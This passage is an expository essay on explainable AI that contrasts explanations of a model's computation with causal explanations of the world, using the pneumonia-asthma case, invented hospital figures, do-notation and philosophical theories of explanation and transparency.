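# Explaining an algorithm's logic and explaining the world behind its outputs

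## Two questions to ask about one prediction

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that studies methods for helping people understand why an AI system produced a particular result. Most of the field deals with machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to many past examples so that people can apply it to new cases. A model is a function that turns inputs into an output, such as a patient's test results into a risk score or an applicant's finances into a credit rating. Hospitals and banks use such models in decisions about people, and patients, doctors, borrowers and regulators want to know why a model produced a given output.

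Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's prediction may want to know how the model computed it, or what in the world makes the predicted thing happen. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) calls these M-type and W-type questions, for model and world, and describes a case where answering the first does not answer the second. A model uses age, profession, exercise habits and body-mass index to put someone's chance of a stroke within five years at 15%, and that figure is exactly right. A list of the inputs that mattered most to the model is still a poor guide to lowering the risk, because changing one of them in real life may change the others too, and an input can be correlated with strokes without contributing to them.

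Much of the literature illustrates the difference with one medical project from the 1990s, in which a model's reasoning was easy to read but also to misunderstand.

### The asthma rule

A team of physicians and computer scientists, based mainly in Pittsburgh, wanted to find as many pneumonia patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, since home treatment costs less and is more comfortable for people with a mild case. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 American states between July 1987 and December 1988. Clinical experts selected 46 findings from the start of each patient's hospital stay, such as age, breathing rate, blood acidity and whether the patient had asthma. Each of these input variables is a feature. The target, the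 real quantity that a model is meant to predict, was whether the patient died in hospital, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) did. The output is the model's estimate of the target, in most of these models a probability of death. The team fitted its models to 9,847 of the cases, called the training data, and tested them on the other 4,352.

They compared eight methods, including neural networks, a program that produced if-then rules, and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. The methods hardly differed in accuracy. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

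On the larger dataset, the neural network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient who had the bad outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. Retellings of the case usually quote a much wider gap from a smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, which had a broader target of death, a severe complication, or an emergency admission to intensive care. For that dataset, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports an AUC of 0.863 for the best neural network and 0.774 for logistic regression. Some of that gap may be accidental, because the regression's AUC reached 0.829 with 800 training cases and then fell with 1,601.

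The rule program was less accurate than the neural networks, but people could read its rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. A finished model in the 1997 comparison held between 90 and 427 such rules, and when they conflicted on a patient, a weighted vote decided the prediction. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a surprising rule the program learned, that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general.

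Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers took the rule to the physicians on the project. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the physicians said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma probably notice trouble with their breathing and seek help sooner. Hospitals then probably admit them at once, perhaps straight into intensive care, and treat them aggressively, and fewer of them die as a result. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the treatment that kept their death rate low.

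The group decided against using the neural networks on patients. Caruana and colleagues were sure that the networks contained the asthma pattern too, but the group could have repaired that, for example by retraining without asthma patients or dropping the asthma feature. The group was worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive care, and a network would recommend sending them home as well. So the group went forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had the asthma pattern too, but the group could fix it by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

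Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger dataset with a generalized additive model, a transparent model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature and, in their version, from some pairs of features. It had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause for both. Their remedy for the asthma term was to delete it from the model or redraw it by hand so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

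### What the rule explains

Two questions about the case sound alike. Why did the model give patients with asthma a low score? And why did these patients die less often?

The rule is a complete answer to the question about the score. If two patients' records differ only in asthma, the asthma rule applies to one of them, and its weight shifts the vote for that patient towards low risk. Anyone who has the rules and their weights can redo the whole calculation by hand. An account of why a model gave its output is an explanation of the model.

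An explanation of the world is an account of what caused the target to have the value it has (philosophers disagree about what makes such an account explanatory). The rule doesn't help here, because it only restates that asthma patients died less often, which is the fact we need to explain. The rule doesn't include intensive care, and couldn't have, because the 46 features describe the patient but not the treatment. The explanation came from physicians who knew how hospitals deal with asthma.

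The rule captures a correlation, which is a tendency of two variables to vary together, whatever the reason. Many different causes can produce the same correlation, and in this case there are plausible ones besides intensive care. In *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia*, Montull, Moreno and colleagues followed 4,079 patients, of whom 139 had asthma. The patients with asthma were younger on average (57 years against 66) and less severely ill on arrival, and 53% of them had used inhaled corticosteroids, against 17% of the rest. Age and several signs of severity were among the 46 features, so the 2015 model had some means of allowing for them, but the features did not include inhaled corticosteroids.

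Later hospital data fit the intensive-care explanation rather poorly. Healio's *Asthma protects against sepsis, sepsis-related mortality* (2017) covers a large American study of patients with infections. After adjustment for factors including age, income and other illnesses, patients with asthma had 0.41 times the odds of dying in hospital and 0.80 times the odds of entering intensive care, compared with patients without asthma. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* reports that the risk reductions also held for pneumonia alone. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 critically ill patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gives a 28-day death rate of 21.6% for those with stable asthma and 34.4% for those without asthma. Unequal access to intensive care can hardly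 explain that difference, because all of these patients were in intensive care.

This evidence doesn't refute the physicians, because it comes from other patients in other decades. Early arrival and prompt treatment could still explain much of the lower risk among patients with asthma. But the asthma rule would have been the same if the physicians had been wrong. Caruana and colleagues write that their models explain their own predictions accurately but "are still based on correlation".

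### An invented hospital

The same records can lead to both a correct prediction and a wrong conclusion. In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 10,000 pneumonia patients, 1,000 of whom have asthma.

| Invented figures | Asthma (1,000 patients) | No asthma (9,000 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get intensive care | 100% | 10% |
| Death rate with intensive care | 8% | 5% |
| Death rate on the ordinary ward | 20% (assumed: no such patient exists) | 11% |
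| Death rate in the hospital's records | 8% | 10.4% |

The 10.4% is the average over the two kinds of care (0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 11%). A model with a feature for asthma but none for care will output 8% for patients with asthma and 10.4% for the others. Both outputs are correct forecasts for patients whom this hospital keeps treating as it always has. Yet with the same care, patients with asthma die more often than the others (8% against 5% in intensive care, and 20% against 11% on the ward).

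A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. The graph for this hospital needs three arrows: from asthma to intensive care, from intensive care to death, and from asthma to death. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, analyses the real case with the same triangle of patient features, treatment and outcome. Asthma raises the risk of death directly and lowers it by leading to intensive care, and in the invented figures the reduction is larger. If nothing else connects the variables, "asthma lowers the risk of death" is true of this hospital with its present routine but false once care is the same for everyone, so anyone asking about causes has to specify what stays fixed.

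The records alone are not enough to determine the graph, because several graphs can fit the same data equally well, as Cooper and his co-authors noted in 1997. We can predict who will die without knowing which graph is right, but we may need to know that to predict what a treatment will do.

What a treatment will do is a question about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to have. The notation is do(X = x). In the invented hospital, 1,900 patients got intensive care (all 1,000 with asthma and 900 of the others) and 125 of them died, so

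P(death | care = intensive) = 125 / 1,900 ≈ 6.6%.

If the hospital gave intensive care to all 10,000 patients, the figure would be

P(death | do(care = intensive)) = 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 5% = 5.3%.

The same sums for the ward give 11% as observed and 11.9% under the intervention do(care = ward). Going by the records, then, intensive care seems to prevent 4.4 deaths per 100 patients, when it would really prevent 6.6. Asthma is responsible for the error. It sends people to intensive care and also makes them likelier to die, and a common cause of two variables, here care and death, is a confounder. (The sums assume that asthma is the only one. In a real hospital the sickest patients tend to get the most care, which would add another.)

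The 20% figure matters most for the decision to admit, but it isn't based on any patient's outcome. This hospital has never treated a pneumonia patient with asthma on the ward, so even ten times as many records of the same kind wouldn't help estimate it. Caruana gave a similar example in an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal: if every patient with a certain heart disease gets a daily aspirin, the data can't show what happens to such patients without it. Randomly assigning pneumonia patients to hospital or home would provide the missing data, but the 1997 study dismissed such a trial as unethical because some severely ill people would end up at home.

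The team therefore had to assume that patients who are very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home, and both the 1995 and the 1997 papers state this openly. The assumption was probably false for people with asthma. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, attribute the whole problem to a mismatch between what the model predicted and what its users wanted to know. The model predicted how likely a patient is to survive with the usual inpatient care, but its users wanted to know how likely the patient is to survive if sent home. Tal locates the mismatch in the target variable. The deaths were counted correctly, but doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone got equal care, and the records could only show who died under the care patients actually got.

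On this view, correcting the asthma weight by hand treats a symptom. Lasko and colleagues criticise the 2015 paper for doing this, though they credit the readable model with revealing the problem. The invented hospital supports their criticism, because deleting the asthma feature there makes the output roughly 10% for everyone, about half the ward risk of a patient with asthma. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) makes the same edit to a later pneumonia model, giving people with asthma an average risk, and describes this as conservative because their true risk may well be higher. How much higher is a fact about the world that someone has to supply to the model.

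Caruana and the critics agree more than their dispute suggests. In the 2017 account, he pointed out that an insurer forecasting its costs should keep the asthma pattern, because patients with asthma do survive more often, but that a hospital using the same model to decide whom to admit should not rely on it. *The risks of risk assessment* (2024) extends the warning to prediction models in general. A patient may appear at low risk because current care is working, and withholding treatment from such patients can harm them.

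### Scores have causes too

A score is also an event, and its immediate causes are the entries in the patient's record and the numbers inside the model. Those numbers come from the training data, which Lasko and colleagues describe as the only channel through which a hospital's local habits can reach a model. If the physicians' account is right, the asthma rule traces back to doctors who hurried certain patients into intensive care in 1987 and 1988, and whose decisions helped produce a low score years later for someone they never met. If the invented hospital had treated everybody alike, a model fitted to its records would give patients with asthma the higher score, even though the new patient's lungs would be no different.

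Sometimes the model's output is itself the event a person wants explained. Tull and colleagues give the example of a bank whose model decides who gets a loan. Because a refusal follows from the model's output, explaining the model explains why an applicant was refused, but it doesn't explain who repays. If having more pets counts in an applicant's favour, a rejected applicant can acquire two and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it.

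The do notation distinguishes the two cases. Changing the asthma entry in a record from "yes" to "no" is an intervention on the model's input. In the invented hospital, it raises the score from 8% to 10.4% but has no effect on the patient's airways. Researchers now check how far a model's response to such edits departs from what medical knowledge predicts. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) simulates reductions in smoking, body-mass index, cholesterol and blood pressure, and counts the patients whose predicted risk then rises.

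Scores can also affect outcomes. Suppose the invented hospital trusted its model and moved patients with asthma to the ordinary ward. About 20% of them would die instead of 8%, and the next model, fitted to the new records, would associate asthma with a higher risk of death.

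## What makes an explanation causal

Since the 1940s, philosophers of science have argued about what turns a set of true statements into an explanation. Most of their answers involve causes, but philosophers disagree about what a cause is and how much an explanation has to include. Their accounts are easiest to compare on concrete cases, such as breast cancer and a neural network that reads mammograms.

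A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes on a transformed total. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Massachusetts General Hospital built an 18-layer network that classifies the breast tissue in mammograms as fatty, scattered, heterogeneous or dense. They trained it on 41,479 images. Its label matched the experts' assessment for 77% of the test images and 90% of images in clinical use. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) uses this network as its main example. Dense tissue is a risk factor for breast cancer, but the network identifies the tissue type, not the disease.

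### Deriving an event from laws

The modern debate began with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948). One of its examples is a mercury thermometer dipped into hot water. The mercury drops a little, then rises fast. It drops because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands and leaves more room inside. It rises because the mercury, once warm, expands much more than the glass.

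Hempel and Oppenheim turn this story into an argument. Some premises state particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, for example that the tube is made of glass. Others state general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, such as how mercury expands with heat. Together they entail E, a description of the event:

C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ; therefore E.

The deduction must be valid and must need at least one law, and the premises must be testable and true. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account ("nomos" is Greek for "law"). Hempel and Oppenheim thought that predictions have exactly the same form as explanations and differ only in timing. We explain E when we know it happened and then look for the premises, and we predict E when we have the premises first and derive it from them. On this view, anyone who can derive an event from true laws in advance already has an explanation of it.

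Two standard counterexamples are meant to show that an argument can satisfy Hempel's conditions and still not explain anything. In the first, a flagpole 10 metres tall casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun stands at 45 degrees. We can derive the length of the shadow from the height h and the sun's angle θ, s = h / tan θ, and this seems to explain the shadow. But we can also derive the height from the shadow, h = s × tan θ, and nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. In the second, a sharp fall in a barometer's reading is always followed by a storm. We can derive the storm from the reading, but a drop in air pressure produces both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* discusses such problems under the heading "Counterexamples to Sufficiency".

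Hempel and Oppenheim called their explanations causal, but they meant only that a regularity connects the conditions cited in the explanation with the event being explained. Such a regularity can also hold when the event causes the conditions or when both have a common cause.

The mammogram network's "dense" label is like the barometer reading. Women whose images get this label will tend to develop breast cancer more often, because the label usually matches the tissue. Someone who knew only the label could forecast cancer better, but the label has no effect on the tissue.

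The deductive-nomological account suits the network better than the disease. We can calculate the label exactly from an image's pixels and the network's weights, but no known law lets us deduce that a particular woman will get breast cancer. To deal with this general problem, Hempel proposed a statistical version in 1962, in which the premises make the event probable without entailing it. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a woman with breast cancer who has a mutation in BRCA1, a gene whose protein helps to repair DNA. The fact that she has the mutation, together with the fact that it raises the risk of breast cancer, explains her disease.

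Páez points out in *Axe the X in XAI* that Hempel wanted an explanation to make the event very probable, which is awkward when the event is a disease that some carriers never get. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that a high probability has no special merit, and that an explanation should get the probabilities right, whatever they are.

Other critics doubted that explanations need laws at all. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* recounts an example from Michael Scriven, in which a car's radiator burst because its owner left it outside without antifreeze on a night when the temperature fell to 10°F (about −12°C). Scriven considered this explanation complete. If someone doubts it, we can mention that water expands when it freezes, but he thought this defends the explanation rather than filling a gap in it. Hempel answered that the law is part of the explanation and that speakers leave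 it out because it is obvious.

### Processes, mechanisms and interventions

Salmon's remedy, from 1984, was to explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it. A causal process can carry a mark, as a moving car carries a scratch, so a moving shadow doesn't qualify. Processes interact when they meet and change each other, as two colliding particles do. On this account, a barometer's reading doesn't explain the storm, because no process runs from its needle to the storm.

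Part of the history of a cancer fits this picture well. Radiation breaks a cell's DNA, and if the repair goes wrong, the cell passes the altered sequence to its descendants, which is almost literally a mark. The BRCA1 mutation fits less easily. It matters because a repair does not happen, and it is unclear how an event that never took place could start a process.

Salmon's account also makes it hard to separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock imagined a billiard player whose cue leaves some blue chalk on the white ball, which passes it on to the next ball. The chalk is a mark that travels through the whole process, but it doesn't affect where the balls go.

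Biologists usually explain things by describing a mechanism. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) reports that the word appeared in 597 titles and abstracts in *Nature* and its sister journals from 1992 to 1997. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Entities are things like proteins and cells, and activities are what they do, such as binding or cutting. In a diagram A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever we can't name the activity. Machamer, Darden and Craver think that Salmon's talk of marks leaves out most of what biologists know about these activities. They also see little use for universal laws in molecular biology, where proteins bind to stretches of DNA in regular ways that no law describes.

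Because they emphasize activities, they say of another disease that it isn't penicillin that makes pneumonia disappear but "what the penicillin does". Similarly, naming BRCA1 doesn't yet explain a cancer. A fuller account would describe how the BRCA1 protein helps bring other proteins to a break in the DNA so that the cell can copy the damaged stretch from an intact duplicate. Without the BRCA1 protein, the cell relies on less accurate repairs. Errors build up, and eventually some disable genes that restrain growth.

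Erasmus and colleagues describe the mammogram network in the same way. Its units and layers are the entities, computing and passing on signals are the activities, and the mechanism runs from the image to the label. Machamer and colleagues allow a description to stop at the level a discipline treats as basic. For people who work on networks, that level is usually the units and their connections, so the description need not go down to the computer's circuits.

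According to James Woodward, X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or the probabilities of its values (summarized in Yao, 2021, *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*). On this account, an explanation describes what would have been different if the causes had been different. In do notation, the simplest version of the test is whether P(Y | do(X = x)) changes with x.

This account handles the examples that troubled the others. If we lengthen the flagpole's shadow by putting a lamp behind it, the pole stays the same height. If we hold the barometer's needle still, the storm still comes. Wiping the chalk off the billiard ball hardly affects its path. A missing repair can count as a cause, because restoring the repair would prevent some cancers.

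Anyone with access to the network can easily test what affects its output by darkening part of an image and running the network again. Researchers can't ethically give women a BRCA1 mutation to see what happens. But a mother who carries the mutation has a one-half chance of passing it to each child, so comparing sisters who did and didn't inherit it comes fairly close to an experiment.

Woodward prefers causal relationships that hold in a wide range of circumstances, and Yao adds that different people need to know about different ones. Someone who asks why a network classifies images as it does may want to know which features of an image matter, or how the mix of labels in the training data shaped its behaviour. These questions lead to different interventions, the first on the image and the second on the dataset. The accounts of mechanism and intervention are easy to combine. Craver, who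 co-wrote the mechanism paper, later treated activities as causes in Woodward's sense.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Even if everyone accepted Woodward's test, a question about evidence would remain. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Tull and colleagues illustrate the highest level with Mary, who may or may not have taken an aspirin last night, and the example extends to the other two.

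| Level | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take an aspirin at night wake up with a headache more often than others? | Records of what people did and how they felt |
| Intervention | How many people would wake up with a headache if everyone took an aspirin? | A randomised trial, or records plus enough knowledge of the causal graph |
| Counterfactual | Mary took no aspirin and has a headache. Would she have one if she had taken it? | Knowledge of how headaches arise in people like Mary, plus what happened to her |

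Suppose half of the people in a town took an aspirin last night, and 60% of them woke up with a headache, compared with 20% of the others. Aspirin might cause headaches, or it might do nothing and the people who took it were the ones who had been drinking. If aspirin causes headaches and nothing else differs between the groups, 60% of the town would have headaches if everyone took it. If aspirin does nothing, 40% would have headaches (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20%) whether or not anyone took it. The records fit both explanations, so they can't establish the effect of aspirin, just as the hospital's records couldn't establish the effect of intensive care. A trial that assigned aspirin at random could.

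A trial still wouldn't tell us about Mary. Imagine that half the people in each arm of a large trial wake up with a headache. Here are two imaginary pills that would both give this result:

| Invented pills | Half of the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Pill with no effect | Headache with or without the pill | No headache with or without the pill |
| Pill with opposite effects | Headache only without the pill | Headache only with the pill |

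With either pill, P(headache | do(pill)) = P(headache | do(no pill)) = 50%. Mary took nothing and has a headache, so she must belong to the half in the middle column. Taking the pill would have prevented her headache if it has opposite effects, but she would still have had the headache if the pill has no effect. The trial can't distinguish these possibilities, however many people take part, because nobody can both take a pill and not take it on the same night.

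Tull and colleagues describe how to answer such a question when we do know the underlying equations. We use what actually happened to work out the background conditions (here, which half Mary belongs to). Then we keep those conditions fixed, set the pill to "taken" and calculate the result. They picture this as two parallel worlds that share the same background. Each level requires strictly more causal knowledge than the one below.

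Evidence from a lower level can still narrow down the answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of every 100 women with a certain mutation get cancer, and that only 12 of the same 100 would have got it without the mutation. Then at most 12 of the 60 cancers would have happened anyway, so the mutation made the difference in at least 48 of them, or 80%. The true share could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and we can't tell which of the women with cancer would have avoided it without the mutation.

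So "this mutation raises the risk of cancer" and "she has cancer because of this mutation" are different claims. (With a neural network we can often ask all three kinds of question about the computation itself, because we can run the same image again with one thing changed.)

### Explaining something to someone

Even a complete and correct set of causes may not satisfy the person who asked for an explanation. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He thought most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions instead of this research. He focuses more on everyday explanations of particular events than on scientific theories.

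One of his main findings is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the alternative. The alternative determines which part of the causal history answers the question. Suppose a woman of 38 has breast cancer. If she asks why she has it and her sister doesn't, her BRCA1 mutation may be a good answer, but only if her sister doesn't carry the mutation too. If she asks why the cancer appeared at 38 and not at 60, the answer might involve an error in one particular cell.

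The same goes for the network. A radiologist who wonders why it labelled an image "heterogeneous" may have expected "scattered" or "dense", and these two questions call for attention to different parts of the image. A printout of every weight and signal would contain all the immediate causes of the label, but she would learn almost nothing from it. Miller titles one section "Causal Attribution is Not Causal Explanation". People expect an explainer to choose one or two causes from a very long list and to take into account what they already believe. He adds that statistics tend to leave people unsatisfied unless they also hear what causes the pattern.

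This makes explanation partly a matter of psychology, which is risky because a false story can also satisfy people. Yao suggests judging separately whether an explanation is true and whether it helps someone understand. Newton's physics is strictly speaking false, but students understand more by starting with it than with relativity. The weights of the mammogram network describe it accurately but don't help most readers understand it.

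### Two separate distinctions

Woodward's test applies equally well to an algorithm's labels and to tumours. Both causal and non-causal claims can therefore be about either the algorithm or the world, which gives four kinds of claim.

| | About the model | About the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Darkening a bright patch in this image changes the network's label from "dense" to "scattered". | An inherited BRCA1 mutation raises a woman's risk of breast cancer. |
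| **Correlational** | The network labels images of younger women "dense" more often than images of older women. | Women with dense breast tissue develop breast cancer more often. |

The two claims about the network are illustrations, but anyone with the network and some mammograms could check claims of this kind. The correlation with age needn't mean the network responds to age, which isn't one of its inputs. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, so a network that recognised dense tissue perfectly would show the same correlation.

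Tull and colleagues think explanations of a model can be causal, although people often take "causal" to mean "about the world" and dismiss such explanations as merely correlational. We can regard a network as a causal graph whose variables are its inputs and units. Many explanation methods are meant to measure how strongly an input affects the output, which is a causal question about the network. But there is normally no reason to assume that the network's causal structure matches the world's.

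*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026), a critique of the field, has a table with the same rows and columns but different entries. The cell for causal relationships in the model contains explanations that correctly identify what causes what inside the network. The other three cells contain mistakes: presenting a correlation within the model as a cause, identifying a real cause within the model but wrongly implying that it works the same way in the world, and presenting a correlational pattern in the model as an explanation of the world.

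These are mostly moves from one cell of the plain table to another, and the list is useful as a set of warnings. But their table has no place for a correct causal explanation of the world, such as the one about BRCA1. This omission fits their thesis that explainable AI "explains" the model by default, but if the table were read as covering all possible explanations, it would imply that every explanation of the world is an error.

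Afroogh and colleagues also have a slightly too simple picture of science, because they treat the deductive-nomological account as a standard for genuine causal explanation. The flagpole and barometer examples show that a valid deduction from true laws can get the causes backwards or miss them.

### Do the accounts apply to neural networks?

Erasmus and colleagues argue that adding complexity to an explanation never stops it from being one, which they call the indefeasibility thesis. They therefore reject the view, held by many people in AI, that networks become less explainable as they become more complex and more accurate. Suppose a label follows from some law L and some facts. If we replace L with a hundred detailed laws that together entail L, the argument becomes longer and much harder to grasp, but it is still a valid deduction from laws. They argue similarly about statistical laws,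 physical processes and mechanisms. Complexity does make an explanation harder for people to understand, and they use "interpretation" to mean turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

On this view, the mammogram network is already explainable in all the traditional ways. Its weights and its rule for choosing the most probable category serve as laws. The training procedure and data explain statistically why it is so often right. The signals between units are causal interactions, and the whole network is a mechanism.

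Páez replies that it is either trivial or false to say that every label has an explanation. It is trivial if an "explanation" is just whatever produced the label, known or unknown. If an explanation has to be a true account that someone can write down, he thinks none of the traditional theories can supply one for a deep network. Some of his reasons are stronger than others.

The objection about laws is probably his best. Hempel said that a law must be general and can't merely summarise a finite number of particular facts, but a list of weights describes only one artefact. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that the weights are among the particular conditions, like the glass of the thermometer, and that the laws are those of the electronics. But then the deduction would have to include the hardware, which they prefer to take for granted. The objection is much weaker if explanations don't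 need laws, as Scriven thought about the radiator and as Machamer and his co-authors think about biology.

Páez also has a point about the statistical account. Hempel wanted to explain individual events, but Erasmus and colleagues use his theory to explain the network's overall accuracy. Knowing that a network is usually right does little to explain how it arrived at a particular label.

Páez's argument about verification is weaker. Many different settings of the weights can predict equally well, and he concludes that we can never know which of them produced a given label. But this shows only that the training data don't determine the weights. After training, the weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can read them. The problem is real for outsiders who can send images to a company's network but can't inspect it.

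Páez calls causal talk about networks "purely analogical", because a network is a mathematical object and its units exchange numbers, not energy. The computer does contain physical causes, but he sees no way to match them to the mathematical steps. This seems to confuse a function with a run of a program. A function has no causes or effects, but running it on a computer is an event that takes time and electricity. Programmers can find where a particular weight is stored in memory, and changing that weight may change the label on the screen. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes the opposite view and recommends using the life sciences' strategies for discovering how complex systems are organised.

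Both sides hold that an explanation has to be true, and both want people to understand these systems better. They disagree about whether even simple networks have explanations of the traditional kinds. The indefeasibility thesis says that an explanation survives added complexity, which helps only if simple networks have such explanations to begin with. Páez thinks they don't, because in his view networks contain no laws, causal processes or mechanisms in the sense that traditional theories of explanation require. His points about laws and physical causes would apply just as well to a network with three units.

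Woodward's account would avoid most of this dispute. Erasmus and colleagues leave it out because they think it brings in standards of depth and satisfaction that shouldn't decide whether something is explainable. Páez finds the omission surprising, since the account doesn't depend on physical laws or mechanisms. Applying it to the mammogram network only requires changing the image or the weights and seeing whether the label changes, which would show what the label depends on.

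## Transparent models and what they leave unexplained

Some models are so simple that nobody needs experiments to find out what their outputs depend on. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that estimates whether someone leaving prison will face another arrest within three years. A person gets one point for having at least two prior arrests, another for having at least five, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for being 18 to 24 on release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. The total determines the risk:

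| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has an estimated risk of 73.1%. Anyone can check this sum, which completely explains the model's output but not why the police rearrest so many people like this. That might depend on what these people do after release, on where the police patrol, or on both.

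### What people mean by transparency

Transparency is the degree to which a person can see and follow how a model computes its output. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers often called models interpretable without saying what they meant, and proposed three properties that were more precise.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The arrest score easily meets this standard, but the pneumonia program, with up to 427 weighted rules, probably doesn't, even though each rule is easy to read. Size matters more here than the type of model, and Lipton thinks a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with a huge number of features.

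Decomposability means that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. "Number of prior arrests" has one, but a feature that engineers made by combining forty measurements may not. Even intuitive weights are fragile, because they depend on which other features the model includes. Lipton mentions flu vaccination, which can have a positive or a negative association with flu depending on whether the model also has features such as old age. Here is how that could happen in an invented town with 1,000 older and 1,000 younger residents:

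| Invented figures | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older residents who catch flu | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger residents who catch flu | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| All residents who catch flu | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

A model whose only feature is vaccination will predict a higher risk for vaccinated people, but if age is added as a feature, vaccination will lower the predicted risk. Both models are fully readable and describe the town's records correctly.

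For Lipton, algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that fits the model to data. We can prove that training a linear model will reach a single best solution, but he saw no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks. The later *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead uses the term to mean understanding the steps by which a finished model produces its output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines it in much the same way. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the three properties, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. The nesting wouldn't hold under Lipton's definitions, since someone could work through a small model by hand without knowing how it was fitted.

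In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, with scientific software in mind. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Climate modellers lose some of it when they add "kludges", local fixes that make the software work but have no theoretical rationale. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. Cosmologists once ran the same calculation in two standard software packages, and differences between the results exposed coding errors that nobody in their field had noticed. Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, which can't be discovered by reading the code.

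People can have any one of these without the others. For example, someone could trace every number through all 18 layers of the mammogram network from the previous section and still be unable to state the rule it uses to distinguish dense tissue from scattered tissue. In Creel's terms, this person lacks functional transparency.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defined opacity, the lack of transparency, relative to a person. A process is opaque to someone who doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that matter for knowing whether and why to trust the result. He also suggested that computers are opaque partly because they work too fast for us to follow, and that a computation would become transparent if we could slow it down and examine each step. Creel replies that speed isn't the real obstacle, since programmers can read the logs afterwards. Checking every step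 of a large program might take longer than a lifetime, and someone who did it might still not understand how the steps work together. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that people use "opacity" both for a property of systems and for the situation of the humans who deal with them, which may be why these arguments are hard to settle.

Florian Boge, another philosopher, distinguishes not knowing how a network works from not knowing what it has learned. In a case Rudin mentions, researchers noticed that a network reading chest X-rays was responding to the word "portable" on some images, which identifies the type of X-ray machine. Someone could have had the full list of weights without realising this. Conversely, knowing that the network had learned to recognise portable machines wouldn't reveal which units did the recognising. Asking what a network has learned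 is closer to asking about the world, because the word presumably helped for a reason, such as hospitals using portable machines for patients too ill to move.

### The case for readable models

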